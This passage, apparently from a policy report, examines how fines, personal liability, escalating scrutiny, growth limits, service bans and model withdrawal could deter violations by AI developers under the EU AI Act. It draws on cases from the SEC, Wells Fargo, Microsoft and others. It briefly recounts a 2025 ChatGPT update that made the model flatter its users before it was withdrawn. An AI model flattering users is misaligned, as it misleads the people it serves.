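| Fiscal year 2024 | More than 70 | More than $600 million |
| January 2025 | 12 | $63.1 million |

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, imposed its own fines for the same conduct. JPMorgan paid the two agencies $200 million in all, and Fortune (2022) reported that the agencies were using this figure as a benchmark for the other large banks. That September, eight firms agreed to pay the SEC $125 million each, and seven of them also paid the CFTC $75 million (Fortune, 2022). After JPMorgan's case, a bank's lawyers could estimate its likely fine from that settlement, without a model of expected penalties.

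The penalties were large for a record-keeping offence but small for the banks. Bank of America paid the two agencies $225 million, less than one day's revenue.

The settlements also affected the firms' daily work. Between 2021 and 2024, 77 members of FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, settled with the SEC, according to Cook and Ruppert's *SEC Off-Channel Communications Settlements*. Each had to hire an independent compliance consultant, adopt the consultant's recommendations and tell the SEC when it disciplined staff over messaging. Because the settlements put their FINRA membership in question, the firms also had to apply to keep it and accept closer supervision.

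Maurin (2023) reported in *Clients versus compliance* that most banks responded by banning the apps outright, while some looked for software to monitor them. A ban is easy to impose, but many of the fined firms already had one, and the SEC objected that staff and their supervisors ignored it. According to A-Team Insight, only half of respondents to a 2024 survey by Global Relay, which sells message-archiving software, thought a ban alone would withstand a regulator's scrutiny.

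Morgan Stanley enforced its ban on messaging apps by taking between a few thousand dollars and more than $1 million from individual bankers, according to the Irish Times' *Morgan Stanley hits bankers with $1m penalties for messaging breaches* (2023). Legal Dive reports that the amount depended partly on how much they had used the apps. Such penalties solve the problem of the manager who gains a bonus while shareholders pay the fine, at least for violations that leave a record on someone's phone.

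The fines clearly influenced boards, budgets and internal rules, but it is much less certain whether they changed the behavior of bankers whose clients prefer WhatsApp. Nobody outside the firms can count unrecorded messages, so we don't know how much their use declined.

### After the SEC changed its mind

The last round of settlements, in January 2025, came a week before SEC chair Gary Gensler was due to step down, and its terms were lighter. Most firms did not have to hire a consultant, and A&O Shearman's *SEC Enters Into Off-Channel Settlements With Twelve Additional Firms* (2025) suggests this may be because they had already made the changes the SEC wanted. Sixteen firms that had settled earlier then asked for similar terms, though not for their money back. According to Simpson Thacher's *SEC Denies Motions Challenging Settlement Terms for Off-Channel Communications* (2025), they wanted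 to be free of the consultants, disciplinary reports and extra supervision, which suggests that these had become the more painful part of the penalty. The SEC refused, though FINRA said it would ease its own supervision.

The SEC has brought no similar cases since, and in April 2026 it disowned the campaign (SEC, 2026). It counted 95 actions and $2.3 billion in penalties, said the actions had shown no direct harm to investors, and called them "a misallocation of Commission resources".

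The rules themselves have not changed. In February 2026 a federal judge in Illinois refused to dismiss a messaging charge that the SEC had brought before its change of course. The defendant had pointed to the new leadership's criticism of such cases, but the judge held that "the rules say what they say" (Choe and Patrone, 2026, *Litigated Off-Channel Communications Charge Survives Motion to Dismiss*). FINRA still enforces its members' record-keeping duties, and fined one firm $750,000 in January 2026.

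The share of financial firms that ban some channels rose from 41% in 2025 to 66% in 2026, and from 39% to 67% in North America, according to Global Relay's *Channel Bans Reach Four-Year High* (2026). If firms simply tracked the expected penalty, they should have relaxed by then. The size of the jump is doubtful because Global Relay has products to sell and different firms may have answered each year. Investment advisers also told a conference that the SEC's inspections had become softer but that they were staying vigilant, according to Global Relay's *SEC's off-channel comms crackdown eases, compliance professionals say*.

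Part of the explanation may be that a ban takes little effort to keep, and no compliance officer wants to be the one who lifted it. A future SEC could also change course again. Firms may equally be replacing expensive monitoring with cheap bans because they think nobody will check, in which case the rise in bans would be a sign that the enforcement threat has weakened.

### Making managers personally liable

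British banking law tries to hold individual decision-makers accountable. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators were often unable to establish who was responsible for what. Under the Senior Managers Regime, in force for banks since March 2016, each senior manager has a written statement of their responsibilities. Regulators can fine or ban a manager if the bank breaks a rule in that manager's area and they can show that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it.

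The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, helps run the regime and has also assessed it. Its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) surveyed 120 firms, and about 95% said the regime had a positive effect on individual behaviour. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, points out that the sample was less than 10% of the institutions covered. The firms were also answering their own supervisor, so they may have been reluctant to criticise the regime. A study by the banks' trade body, UK Finance, also found that most respondents saw meaningful change, according to Freshfields' *UK Finance report on the impact of the Senior Managers and Certification*. Both studies rely on bankers' accounts of their own conduct.

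Penalties have been rare enough to surprise lawyers, according to Jones. In 2018 regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower, and the bank cut his bonus by £500,000. The case closest to an AI release came in 2023, when the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. TSB had moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, and many could not use their accounts properly for weeks. The PRA found that Abarca had not done enough to check that a key supplier was ready.

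The PRA sees the Senior Managers & Certification Regime mainly as a supervisory tool and accepts that cases take a long time, according to Simmons & Simmons' *PRA Report* (2020). A manager whose name is on the document has a reason to ask hard questions before a launch, even if fines are rare, but also a reason to collect paperwork proving that they took reasonable steps. The British government now wants to make the regime less burdensome without making it less effective, according to HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2025).

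Prison is a stronger threat in principle, but it deters managers only if they know about it and believe it. A year after Australia introduced criminal penalties for cartels, researchers surveyed the public, including 567 business people whose work could bring them into contact with cartels. Competition Policy International's *Education Before Enforcement* reports that the results exposed weaknesses in the assumption that the new penalties would deter.

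The manager in the earlier example weighed a $1 million bonus against a $140,000 share of the company's expected penalty. Suppose the regulator also fined the manager $2 million whenever it fined the company. With the same 15% chance and five-year delay, the fine would add $186,000 to the manager's expected loss, which would still be smaller than the bonus. If the regulator also banned the manager from the industry, costing them $10 million in earnings, the expected loss would rise to about $1.26 million and the manager would run the test. Neither Article 101 of the AI Act nor California's SB 53 provides for fines or bans on individual managers.

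### Credit for compliance programmes

A regulator can also encourage firms to police themselves by reducing the fine for those with a good compliance programme. The US federal sentencing guidelines do this by formula. A convicted company starts with a score of five points, which sets the fine at between one and two times a base amount. An effective compliance programme takes off three points, which lowers the fine to between 0.4 and 0.8 times the base, a cut of 60%.

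The legal scholar Jennifer Arlen explained in 1994 why a firm might need such a reward. Suppose a firm without a programme commits ten violations a year and is fined for 15% of them, an average of 1.5 fines. A programme cuts the violations to six, but it also creates records and reports that double the chance of a fine for each one to 30%. The firm now pays an average of 1.8 fines a year, despite committing fewer violations. It needs a discount of at least 17% to offset the increase in fines, before counting the cost of the programme.

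Kimberly Krawiec objects in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003) that a regulator cannot easily tell a real programme from a fake one. A firm can hire a compliance officer, write a code of conduct and send everyone on a course without preventing a single violation. If it still gets the discount, breaking the law costs it less. Krawiec found little evidence that such programmes reduced misconduct, and warned that firms might spend heavily on structures that mainly limited their liability.

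The sociologist Lauren Edelman described a slower process. When a law is vague, firms work out for themselves what compliance looks like, and their lawyers and consultants spread the resulting policies and procedures. Judges then come to treat these as proof of compliance, so firms end up defining the law that is supposed to bind them. Edelman and colleagues (2011) studied 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly deferred to employers' policies and procedures without examining whether they worked.

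Defenders of credit for compliance programmes reply that authorities can ask for results. Under their guidance, US prosecutors consider whether a programme is well designed, has enough resources and authority, and works in practice. Courts gave the reduction for an effective programme to only 11 of the 4,946 organisations sentenced between 1992 and 2021. That answers the charge that firms get credit for programmes that exist only on paper, but a discount that almost no one gets is not much of an incentive. The European Commission avoids the problem in cartel cases by giving no discount for compliance programmes.

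Credit for reporting a violation is easier to defend because the regulator knows whether the firm reported it. One firm in the SEC's last round of messaging cases paid only $600,000 because it had reported itself, according to BCLP's *SEC Off-Channel Communications Enforcement Sweep Continues*, while others paid up to $12 million. The firms differed in size, so self-reporting explains only part of that gap.

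Edelman's process could easily repeat itself in AI. The EU's Code of Practice asks developers to write a safety framework, which the leading companies had already invented for themselves. When the Commission gives credit for commitments under the Code, it could reward the kind of assessment that 82% of the privacy professionals noyb surveyed described, if it checks mainly that the framework exists and that somebody followed its steps.

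### Who can stop an AI release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 has an internal Safety Advisory Group recommend safeguards for dangerous capabilities. The company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. In October 2025, as part of its restructuring, OpenAI agreed with California's Attorney General that this committee can halt a release even when the framework would allow it. The committee therefore has a real veto, which OpenAI promised to an official who can go to court. But it can use the veto only if somebody tells it about a problem in time.

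Under Anthropic's policy in force from May 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough, and informed the board. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework leaves approval to the company's internal governance bodies. Neither arrangement gives the legal department its own veto, although its advice presumably counts.

Signatories to the Code of Practice commit to spelling out who is responsible for systemic risk at each level, for example a board committee, a chief risk officer and an internal auditor. These assignments resemble the British statements of responsibilities but carry no personal penalties. Signatories also commit to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. SB 53 requires large developers to describe the internal governance that ensures they follow their published frameworks.

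The frameworks justify holding back a model by the harm it could do. OpenAI's, for example, covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Neither it nor the 2025 Anthropic and Google DeepMind frameworks appear to list fines as a reason to delay a release. A public document would probably leave fines out anyway, so their absence is weak evidence of what executives discuss in private.

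The effect of legal risk is easier to see in decisions about where to release a model. In 2024 Meta said it would withhold its Llama models that process images from the EU because of the region's unpredictable regulation, and the licence for Llama 4, released in April 2025, still denied companies and individuals based there the right to use such models. In July 2025 Meta also refused to sign the Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty. Legal risk can therefore change product decisions, at least in a company that European regulators had already fined heavily. But Meta restricted where the models were available without changing the models themselves, which does nothing for people harmed by them elsewhere.

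Under SB 53, a large developer also risks a penalty if it breaks its own published framework, and the easiest way to reduce that risk is to promise less. A developer may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause training unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind. It said that stopping while competitors carried on would not make anyone safer, and there is no sign that the California penalty played a part. OpenAI's framework also lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. A lawyer trying to delay a release therefore has to argue that avoiding a California penalty of at most $1 million matters more than keeping up with a competitor's launch.

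## Warnings, orders, growth limits and bans

That lawyer would have a better argument if the regulator could stop the launch. Many regulators can suspend a product, limit a company's growth or close it down, which can cost the company far more than a fine. But these sanctions also hurt customers, so a company may doubt that the regulator would ever use them.

### The enforcement pyramid

The standard advice on combining gentle and harsh measures comes from Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992). In their main example, the regulator starts with persuasion. If the firm does not comply, the regulator sends a warning letter, then imposes a fine, then prosecutes, then suspends the firm's licence and finally revokes it. Once the firm cooperates, the regulator eases off. They draw these steps as a pyramid because most cases should end at the bottom.

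Starting gently saves money because inspectors spend less time in court and more time inspecting. It also helps inspectors learn about problems. In Braithwaite's fieldwork in coal mines and nursing homes, staff often told friendly inspectors about hazards that head office had refused to pay to fix. Many managers obey the law because it is the law, so punishing them for a first mistake can destroy their goodwill.

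The steps at the top are for managers who care only about profit. They will settle early if they can see what will happen if they refuse. But a harsh top step does not work without the steps below it. An agency whose only power is to take a television station off the air cannot use that power over a minor breach, and the station knows this. Ayres and Braithwaite compare such an agency to a country that has nuclear weapons but no army.

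A study of 96 Australian agencies found that a group of them had enormous powers, such as taking over banks or stopping production on oil rigs, but almost never used them. The theory predicts this pattern if the powers work as threats, but we would also see it if the agencies were too timid to use them. The study could not measure whether the agencies achieved their aims.

*Really responsive regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) collects the main objections to the pyramid. If a violation could cause a catastrophe, there may be no time to escalate one step at a time. Firms may respond more to competition than to the regulator. The pyramid can also be unfair, because a firm that does great harm but cooperates may be punished less than one that resists over something trivial. Braithwaite's *Responsive regulation* describes starting at the bottom as a presumption. This leaves room for exceptions,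 which would seem to include a model that might help someone build a weapon.

### Waiting for the second warning

If the regulator always starts with persuasion, a firm can break a rule without penalty until the first warning arrives. In the earlier example, the developer gained $300 million by skipping a safety test and releasing a model a month early. If the AI Office's first response is a letter, the developer can promise to run the test next time and keep the $300 million.

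Laura Langbein and Cornelius Kerwin modelled a related problem in 1985. A firm that expects to negotiate with the regulator may gain by holding out, because it at least postpones the cost of complying and may win concessions. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that the regulator should move such a firm up the pyramid, with heavier penalties and more inspections, until holding out no longer benefits it.

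Their reply works for a factory that keeps polluting after the warning, but it is weaker for a violation that has already ended, such as skipping a test before a release. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that persuasion fails with a purely profit-seeking firm that the regulator deals with only once. But the AI Office will deal with the large developers repeatedly, so it can respond to a first offence by treating the next release more strictly.

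### Harrington's two groups

The economist Winston Harrington modelled this kind of memory in 1988 to explain why American polluters seemed to comply most of the time although they were rarely fined. *Implementing Environmental Regulation* (Heyes, 2000) reports that the authorities in Connecticut knew of about 800 violations in an average year but penalised only 21, with an average penalty of $221. But compliance may have been much lower than it looked. Heyes also cites a 1979 government estimate that only 3% of the sites officially counted as meeting air pollution limits really met them.

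In Harrington's model, the regulator divides firms into two groups. It rarely inspects firms in group 1 and fines them lightly, but moves any firm it catches into group 2, where inspections are frequent and fines heavy. A firm can return to group 1 only after an inspector finds it complying. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested the model with these numbers:

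| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of inspection in each period | 20% | 50% |
| Fine if caught | 50 | 300 |
| Expected fine | 10 | 150 |
| After an inspection | A violator moves to group 2 | A complying firm has a 90% chance of returning to group 1 |

Suppose complying costs 200 per period. That is more than the expected fine in either group, so a firm that ignored the future would never comply. But a firm that keeps violating in group 2 stays there for good. If it values each period at 90% of the one before, its expected fines have a present cost of 1,500. If it complies, it has a 45% chance in each period of returning to group 1, where it can violate cheaply until the regulator catches it again. By Cason and Gangadharan's formulas, complying in group 2 and violating in group 1 has a present cost of 877. The firm would comply in group 2 even if complying cost 350, more than twice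 the expected fine there, an effect economists call leverage.

The same firm always violates in group 1, however, and with these numbers it spends only 31% of its time in group 2. The regulator can raise that share by making group 2 harder to leave. If the chance of returning to group 1 after a clean inspection falls from 90% to 30%, the firm still complies in group 2 and spends 57% of its time there. At 10%, the firm stops complying altogether because it is so unlikely to return, so the regulator needs to give past offenders a realistic chance of returning.

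Cason and Gangadharan had 114 students play the firm for small sums of money. With a compliance cost of 200 and a 90% chance of return, the model predicts no compliance in group 1 and full compliance in group 2. The students complied 11% of the time in group 1 and 63% in group 2, so leverage worked, but less sharply than in theory.

Harrington also assumed that all firms are identical and that the regulator knows their costs. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, shows that the result may not hold without those assumptions. Heyes and Rickman, in *Regulatory dealing*, explain the same puzzle another way. Suppose a firm faces two rules that each cost 15 to follow, and the maximum fine for breaking either is 10. If the regulator fines every violation, the firm breaks both rules and pays 20. If the regulator ignores one violation in return for compliance with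 the other rule, the firm obeys that rule and pays 15. The AI Office could make a similar trade by tolerating late paperwork from a developer that improves its safety tests. But a developer that would have obeyed both rules might then obey only one.

The Commission has already divided model developers into groups somewhat like Harrington's. Christoph notes that, under its guidelines, the Commission will place more trust in companies that sign the Code of Practice and send more requests for information to those that do not. This creates leverage only if signatories that break their commitments lose the lighter treatment.

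### Evidence from American polluters

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses a similar system for air pollution. It labels plants with serious or repeated violations "high priority violators", inspects them more often and fines them more until they have fixed every problem. A Texas oil refinery received this status in 2011 after a wrongly closed valve caused a leak. The next year it had a minor release similar to earlier ones, but the fine was doubled. The refinery then invested in pollution control and monitoring, and left the list in 2013.

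Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2018), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, used 2.3 million quarterly records of industrial plants to estimate how costly fines, inspections and new equipment were to the plants. In simulations of other enforcement policies, having harsher penalties for repeat offenders mattered much more than raising those penalties further. If the EPA treated all violators alike and collected the same total in fines, pollution damage would rise by 164%. To prevent that increase without escalating penalties, it would have to collect about six times as much in fines. Doubling the fines for high-priority violators would reduce damage by only 3.3%.

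These figures come from a model in which plants correctly predict how the regulator will treat them, which is a strong assumption for a regulator as new as the AI Office. The simulation without escalation also removes the other burdens of high priority status, so the 164% is not the effect of fines alone.

Texas goes further and holds a company's record at one plant against its other plants. The state regulator scores each plant on its violations over the last five years and each owner on the average of its plants' scores. Leisten and Vreugdenhil (2026), in *Dynamic Regulation with Firm Linkages*, studied 7,379 plants regulated for water pollution and hazardous waste. A typical plant had a 28% chance of inspection in a year if its record was clean, and a 44% chance if both it and its owner had very bad records.

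Leisten and Vreugdenhil simulated a budget increase that raised the average chance of inspection by ten percentage points. For firms with several plants, sending the extra inspectors to plants with bad scores reduced the social cost of violations by 55% compared with spreading them evenly. Sending them to all the plants of owners with bad scores reduced it by 76%. Most of the gain came from deterrence, because a manager who cuts corners at one plant brings inspectors to the others. Deterrence works only if firms believe the regulator will follow through. A smaller part of the gain came from finding the plants that respond most to inspections, which a regulator would have reason to visit anyway.

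A developer with several models is like a company with several plants. After a violation involving one model, the AI Office could examine the developer's other models more closely, including its next release. This could worry the developer more than a modest fine, and it would not interrupt service for users.

### A limit on growth

In September 2016 the American bank Wells Fargo agreed to pay $185 million because its staff had opened accounts without customers' permission. More abuses came to light, and in February 2018 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, barred it from growing. The limit was $1.95 trillion in assets (Schroeder and Anand, 2025, *Fed lifts Wells Fargo’s asset cap, citing progress from sales scandal*). To have the limit removed, the bank had to improve its governance and risk management and complete an outside review of the changes (Federal Reserve, 2025). The order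 also required the bank to replace three directors (ICBA, 2025, *Fed lifts growth restriction on Wells Fargo*).

The limit lasted more than seven years, until 3 June 2025. Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Asset Cap Lifted by Fed, Paving Way for Growth* (2025) called it an unprecedented punishment and reported that the bank's shares surged when it ended.

The Federal Reserve could keep the limit in place for so long partly because existing customers kept their accounts and loans. The cost to the bank also rose over time, since its rivals kept growing. In 2018 Wells Fargo expected the limit to reduce that year's profit by $300 million to $400 million, already more than the 2016 penalty. The Federal Reserve could also adjust the limit, and in April 2020 it let the bank exceed the limit to make emergency pandemic loans to small businesses. But the limit lasted seven years, so it evidently did not make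 the bank fix its controls quickly.

### Switching off ChatGPT and X

On 30 March 2023 Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, and the regulator then published a list of changes that would let the service return. By 28 April ChatGPT was back, with a fuller privacy notice, a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and a question about the user's age. The regulator got these changes within a month, but a court later annulled the fine it imposed in the same case.

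OpenAI could make the changes cheaply, so the case does not show that a short ban would have forced it to make expensive ones. Some people also got around the ban. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the output of Italian programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while the use of tools for bypassing the block increased.

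Brazil's Supreme Court suspended the social network X on 30 August 2024. X had refused to block certain accounts, closed its Brazilian office and failed to appoint a legal representative. The court ordered internet providers to block the site and threatened people who evaded the block with fines of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) a day. It also took money from the accounts of Starlink, another of Elon Musk's companies, to cover X's unpaid fines. X then blocked the accounts, appointed a representative and paid a total of 28.6 million reais (about $5 million). The court let it return on 8 October.

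X could easily have paid $5 million in August, so it probably changed its mind because it had lost its Brazilian users. Many of them had moved to a rival network, Bluesky, which gained more than two million users within days. The court could also block X without the company's cooperation, by giving orders to internet providers. A regulator could block a chatbot's website in the same way, but it would struggle to block a model built into thousands of other companies' products.

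### Orders to delete algorithms

The FTC, which imposed Facebook's $5 billion penalty, has several times ordered companies to delete algorithms they built with data they should not have had. In January 2021 it announced a settlement requiring Everalbum, a photo app, to delete facial recognition algorithms developed with customers' pictures. In March 2022 the company formerly called Weight Watchers agreed to delete algorithms derived from children's data and pay $1.5 million. In December 2023 the FTC barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security purposes for five years and ordered it to delete the images it had collected and the algorithms developed from them.

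Deletion takes away what the company gained, which is useful to an agency that usually cannot fine a first offence. But it may come too late. Everalbum had closed its photo app months before the settlement, and its successor company said its latest facial recognition model used none of the app's data. An AI developer that replaces its models every six months could also lose little by deleting an old one.

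Deleting a current general-purpose model would be much harsher. If training cost $1 billion and 1% of the training data was unlawful, the developer would lose the whole investment over that 1%. A court might well find this disproportionate. The regulator would also have to check that no copy survived and that the developer had not used the old model to train a new one.

### Microsoft's daily penalties and its broken promise

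In March 2004 the European Commission fined Microsoft €497 million for abusing its market power and ordered it to give competitors the technical information they needed to make their server software work with Windows. Microsoft paid the fine but did not fully obey the order. In July 2006 the Commission imposed a penalty of €280.5 million, or €1.5 million for each of 187 days of non-compliance. Microsoft complied in October 2007, three and a half years after the order. In 2008 the Commission imposed another penalty of €899 million because Microsoft had charged competitors too much for the information. A court later cut that penalty to €860 million.

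Microsoft's later penalties came to more than twice its original fine. A daily penalty addresses the problem of the second warning, because the firm owes more for each day it delays. But Microsoft's daily penalty of €1.5 million was under 2% of its daily revenue at the time, and the company could reasonably have judged that keeping the information from competitors was worth more. The Commission cannot impose daily penalties on developers of general-purpose models.

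Binding commitments worked faster at first. In December 2009 Microsoft settled a separate case by promising to show European Windows users a screen on which they could choose a web browser. The Commission made the promise binding for five years. From May 2011 to July 2012 the screen was missing from a version of Windows, and about 15 million users never saw it. The Commission fined Microsoft €561 million in 2013. It had to prove only that Microsoft had broken its promise, which Microsoft admitted, and not that the company had abused its power. But the Commission had relied on Microsoft's own compliance reports and missed the problem for more than a year.

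### Would the Commission withdraw a popular model?

The most severe measure against a general-purpose model is an order to withdraw it from the EU market. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature alone had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025. Withdrawing the model behind such a service would harm all those users and the companies that had built products on the model.

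Suppose losing a model costs its European users €1 billion a month, and a fault in the model creates a risk of a disaster costing €1 trillion. If withdrawing the model removed the whole risk, it would be worthwhile when the chance of disaster exceeded one in 1,000 a month. But if Europe accounts for only a fifth of the model's use, withdrawing it there might remove only a fifth of the risk, and the chance would then have to exceed one in 200 a month. Few regulators would have evidence of so large a risk before anything went wrong.

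The threshold is lower if users have a good substitute. If the developer's previous model gives them 90% of the value, withdrawing the new one costs them €100 million a month, and the threshold falls to one in 2,000. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, then withdrew it within four days, and people carried on with the earlier version. Four months later it replaced GPT-4o with a more capable model, but people had become attached to GPT-4o, and so many complained that OpenAI brought it back for paying users within days.

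A threat to order a model's withdrawal is most believable in the first days after release, when customers have not yet built on the model and the previous version is still running. It is also believable against a small developer with many rivals. Withdrawing a model that anyone can download achieves little, because the copies remain in use. For a flagship model that has been on sale for a year, managers can reasonably expect the Commission to order withdrawal only in an emergency.

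### Narrower steps

The Commission has several options between a fine and a full withdrawal, and Article 93 seems broad enough for most of them.

| Step | What the developer loses | What existing users lose |
|---|---|---|
| Return to the previous version | The new model's advantage over rivals | The improvements |
| Switch off one function, such as acting on websites without supervision | Revenue from that function | That function |
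| Accept no new customers | Growth | Nothing |
| Delay the next release | Its lead over rivals | Nothing they already have |
| Withdraw the model from the EU | All its EU revenue | The model |

A delay is a fitting penalty for a developer that skipped a test to release early, because it takes back the time the developer gained. In the worked example, each month of delay costs $300 million. With a 25% chance that the AI Office detects and pursues the violation, the threat of a three-month delay adds $225 million to the expected cost of skipping the test. The fine adds another $140 million, bringing the total to $365 million, which exceeds the $300 million gain. By contrast, if withdrawal would cost the developer $5 billion but its managers put the chance of withdrawal at 1%, that threat adds only $50 million.

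The AI Act does not mention delaying a future release, and the developer might argue that the Commission cannot restrict a model that is not yet on the market. But there is a precedent in privacy law. In June 2023 Google postponed the European launch of its chatbot Bard after the Irish regulator said it had not received enough information. Google launched it a month later with more explanation and more user controls, and agreed to a review after three months.

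The developer of a model with systemic risk could also offer a delay as a binding commitment. The commitment could state what will happen if the developer misses a deadline, for example that it will switch off a function until an outside tester approves it. The developer would then have little to gain by waiting for another warning.

One weakness of commitments is that Article 101 does not list breaking them among the failures that the Commission can fine. The Commission might have to argue that the developer had ignored a requested measure, or prove that it had broken the underlying rule. Commitments spared the Commission from having to prove such a breach in the browser case. It could reduce this risk by formally requesting the same measure if the developer breaks its promise, because it can fine a refusal.

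## The regulator's staff, money and political backing

The Commission can fine a developer that refuses a measure only if the AI Office has staff free to prepare the case and the commissioners are willing to adopt the decision. Developers can judge both from public information, such as staff numbers, postponed deadlines and the US government's reaction to earlier fines. In the formula for the expected cost of a violation, a staff shortage lowers the chance of detection, d, and the chance of pursuit, a. Political pressure also lowers a, and it can shrink the fine or end the case during an appeal.

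### More violators than cases

Suppose the AI Office's unit for the most advanced models has 36 people. Half of them are busy with routine evaluations, and a contested case occupies nine people for three years, so the unit can run two cases at a time. Suppose also that each developer gains $300 million by skipping a safety test, and that a developer that is pursued faces a $1.5 billion fine in five years, with a 60% chance that the fine survives appeal. Discounted at 10% a year, the expected fine is $559 million in today's money, so a developer complies only if it thinks the chance of being pursued is above 54%.

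Suppose also, generously, that the Office detects every violation. If three developers skip the test, each has a 67% chance of being pursued and would do better to comply. If four skip it, the chance falls to 50% and skipping is profitable for all of them. A developer that expects at most two others to break the rule will comply, and one that expects three or more to break it will join them. If developers share either expectation, their choices can make it come true. With 160 people and the same division of work, the unit could run eight cases, and skipping would become profitable only if at least 15 developers did it.

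Mark Kleiman and Beau Kilmer showed in *The Dynamics of Deterrence* (2009) that an authority with few sanctions can deter more violations by concentrating them than by spreading them evenly, especially if it gives warning first. If the AI Office announced the order in which it would pursue violators, the first developer on the list would comply because it would be certain to face a case otherwise. The second, expecting the first to comply, would know it was next and comply too, and so on down the list, so the Office might never need its second team. But it would have to justify the order, because a developer near the top could complain of unequal treatment.

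Extra case staff can't make up for poor detection. If the Office detects only half of all violations, the chance of pursuit can't exceed 50%, and skipping this test stays profitable no matter how many lawyers the Office hires.

### Staff and budgets

Days before the Commission's powers took effect, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates advanced models had 36 people. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen had earlier told Parliament that the AI safety unit had more than 40 people, most with technical backgrounds, out of more than 140 in the whole AI Office (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The gap may reflect departures or a different way of counting. The news site Forkast has since put the Office's total staff at roughly 165.

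Christoph reported in May 2026 that the think tank Pour Demain had recommended at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a short Czech article, reports that eight think tanks made the same request in an open letter. Comparing the 36 officials in the article's title with the 160 requested is a little unfair, because people outside the safety unit also work on the rules for models. The Commission can also hire outside experts, although Christoph warns that few are qualified to test the most advanced models.

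| Body | Staff | Money | Can it penalise developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office, safety unit | 36 to just over 40 in 2026 | No separate figure | Through the Commission |
| AI Office, total | More than 140 in 2026 | €46.5 million at the start | Through the Commission |
| Commission's Digital Services Act team | About 200 planned for the end of 2025 | About €58 million in fees for 2024 | Yes, as online platforms |
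| Commission's competition department | Roughly 900 | No separate figure | Yes, for antitrust violations |
| Irish Data Protection Commission | More than 200 | About €28 million in 2024 | Yes, for privacy violations |
| UK AI Security Institute | About 250 in August 2025 | £66 million a year | No |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | No figure | $15 million | No |

The competition department's staff also review mergers and government subsidies, so well under 900 of them work on fines. The two bodies at the bottom study and test models but don't enforce any law. The UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, probably twice the total staff of the AI Office's safety unit. The institute's American counterpart has too little money for its tasks, according to IFP, a think tank in Washington.

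Finding staff is a bigger problem for the AI Office than funding their posts. At €150,000 a post, growing the unit from 36 to 160 people would add less than €19 million a year to its costs. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found the Office advertising salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 in 2025, while technical staff at leading AI companies could earn more than $1 million. Applicants had to be EU citizens, and hiring took months, during which some applicants took other jobs. At least two of the Office's staff had moved to the British institute, which can hire people of almost any nationality for many technical roles.

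A fairly small regulator can impose very large fines. The Irish authority has fined technology companies more than €4 billion with a couple of hundred staff, but it has to defend most of those decisions in court while it investigates new cases. The Irish Times' *How Ireland's regulators are taking action against Big Tech* reported in February 2026 that the authority was starting another inquiry into X while others into TikTok, Google and Meta were still open. Each appeal takes up staff who could otherwise work on the next case, so a large company gains something from appealing even if it loses.

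National AI authorities are further behind. In March the Commission's list of national contact points had only eight entries, and in August Gao still described national preparations as lagging. A country missing from the list may still have an authority, and a listed authority may have hardly any staff. But a recruitment agency in a country with no working authority has little to fear from the AI Act, however high the maximum fine is.

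### Tariffs and visa bans

AI Office staff prepare fines against model developers, but the European Commission adopts them and also negotiates the EU's trade agreements. Since 2025, the US government has repeatedly linked fines to trade talks.

| EU penalty | US response |
|---|---|
| April 2025: Apple €500 million, Meta €200 million | The White House called the fines economic extortion |
| September 2025: Google €2.95 billion | President Trump threatened a trade investigation the same day |
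| December 2025: X €120 million | Within three weeks the State Department barred former commissioner Thierry Breton and four campaigners from the United States |
| July 2026: Google €890 million | Trump announced a trade investigation the next day |

The EU issued the July 2026 fine under the Digital Markets Act, its competition law for the largest platforms. Two days earlier, US lawmakers had urged Trump to investigate that law (Stanciuc's *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (2026)). The investigation would use Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets a president impose tariffs on countries whose trade practices the US considers unreasonable or discriminatory. Trump predicted "a substantial TARIFF" and said the penalties would be "entirely reversed" (Superville and Binkley's *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices* (2026)). The US trade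 representative, Jamieson Greer, said the fine created uncertainty for the EU's trade deal with the United States (Euronews' *Google fine 'creates uncertainty' for EU-US trade deal, USTR says* (2026)).

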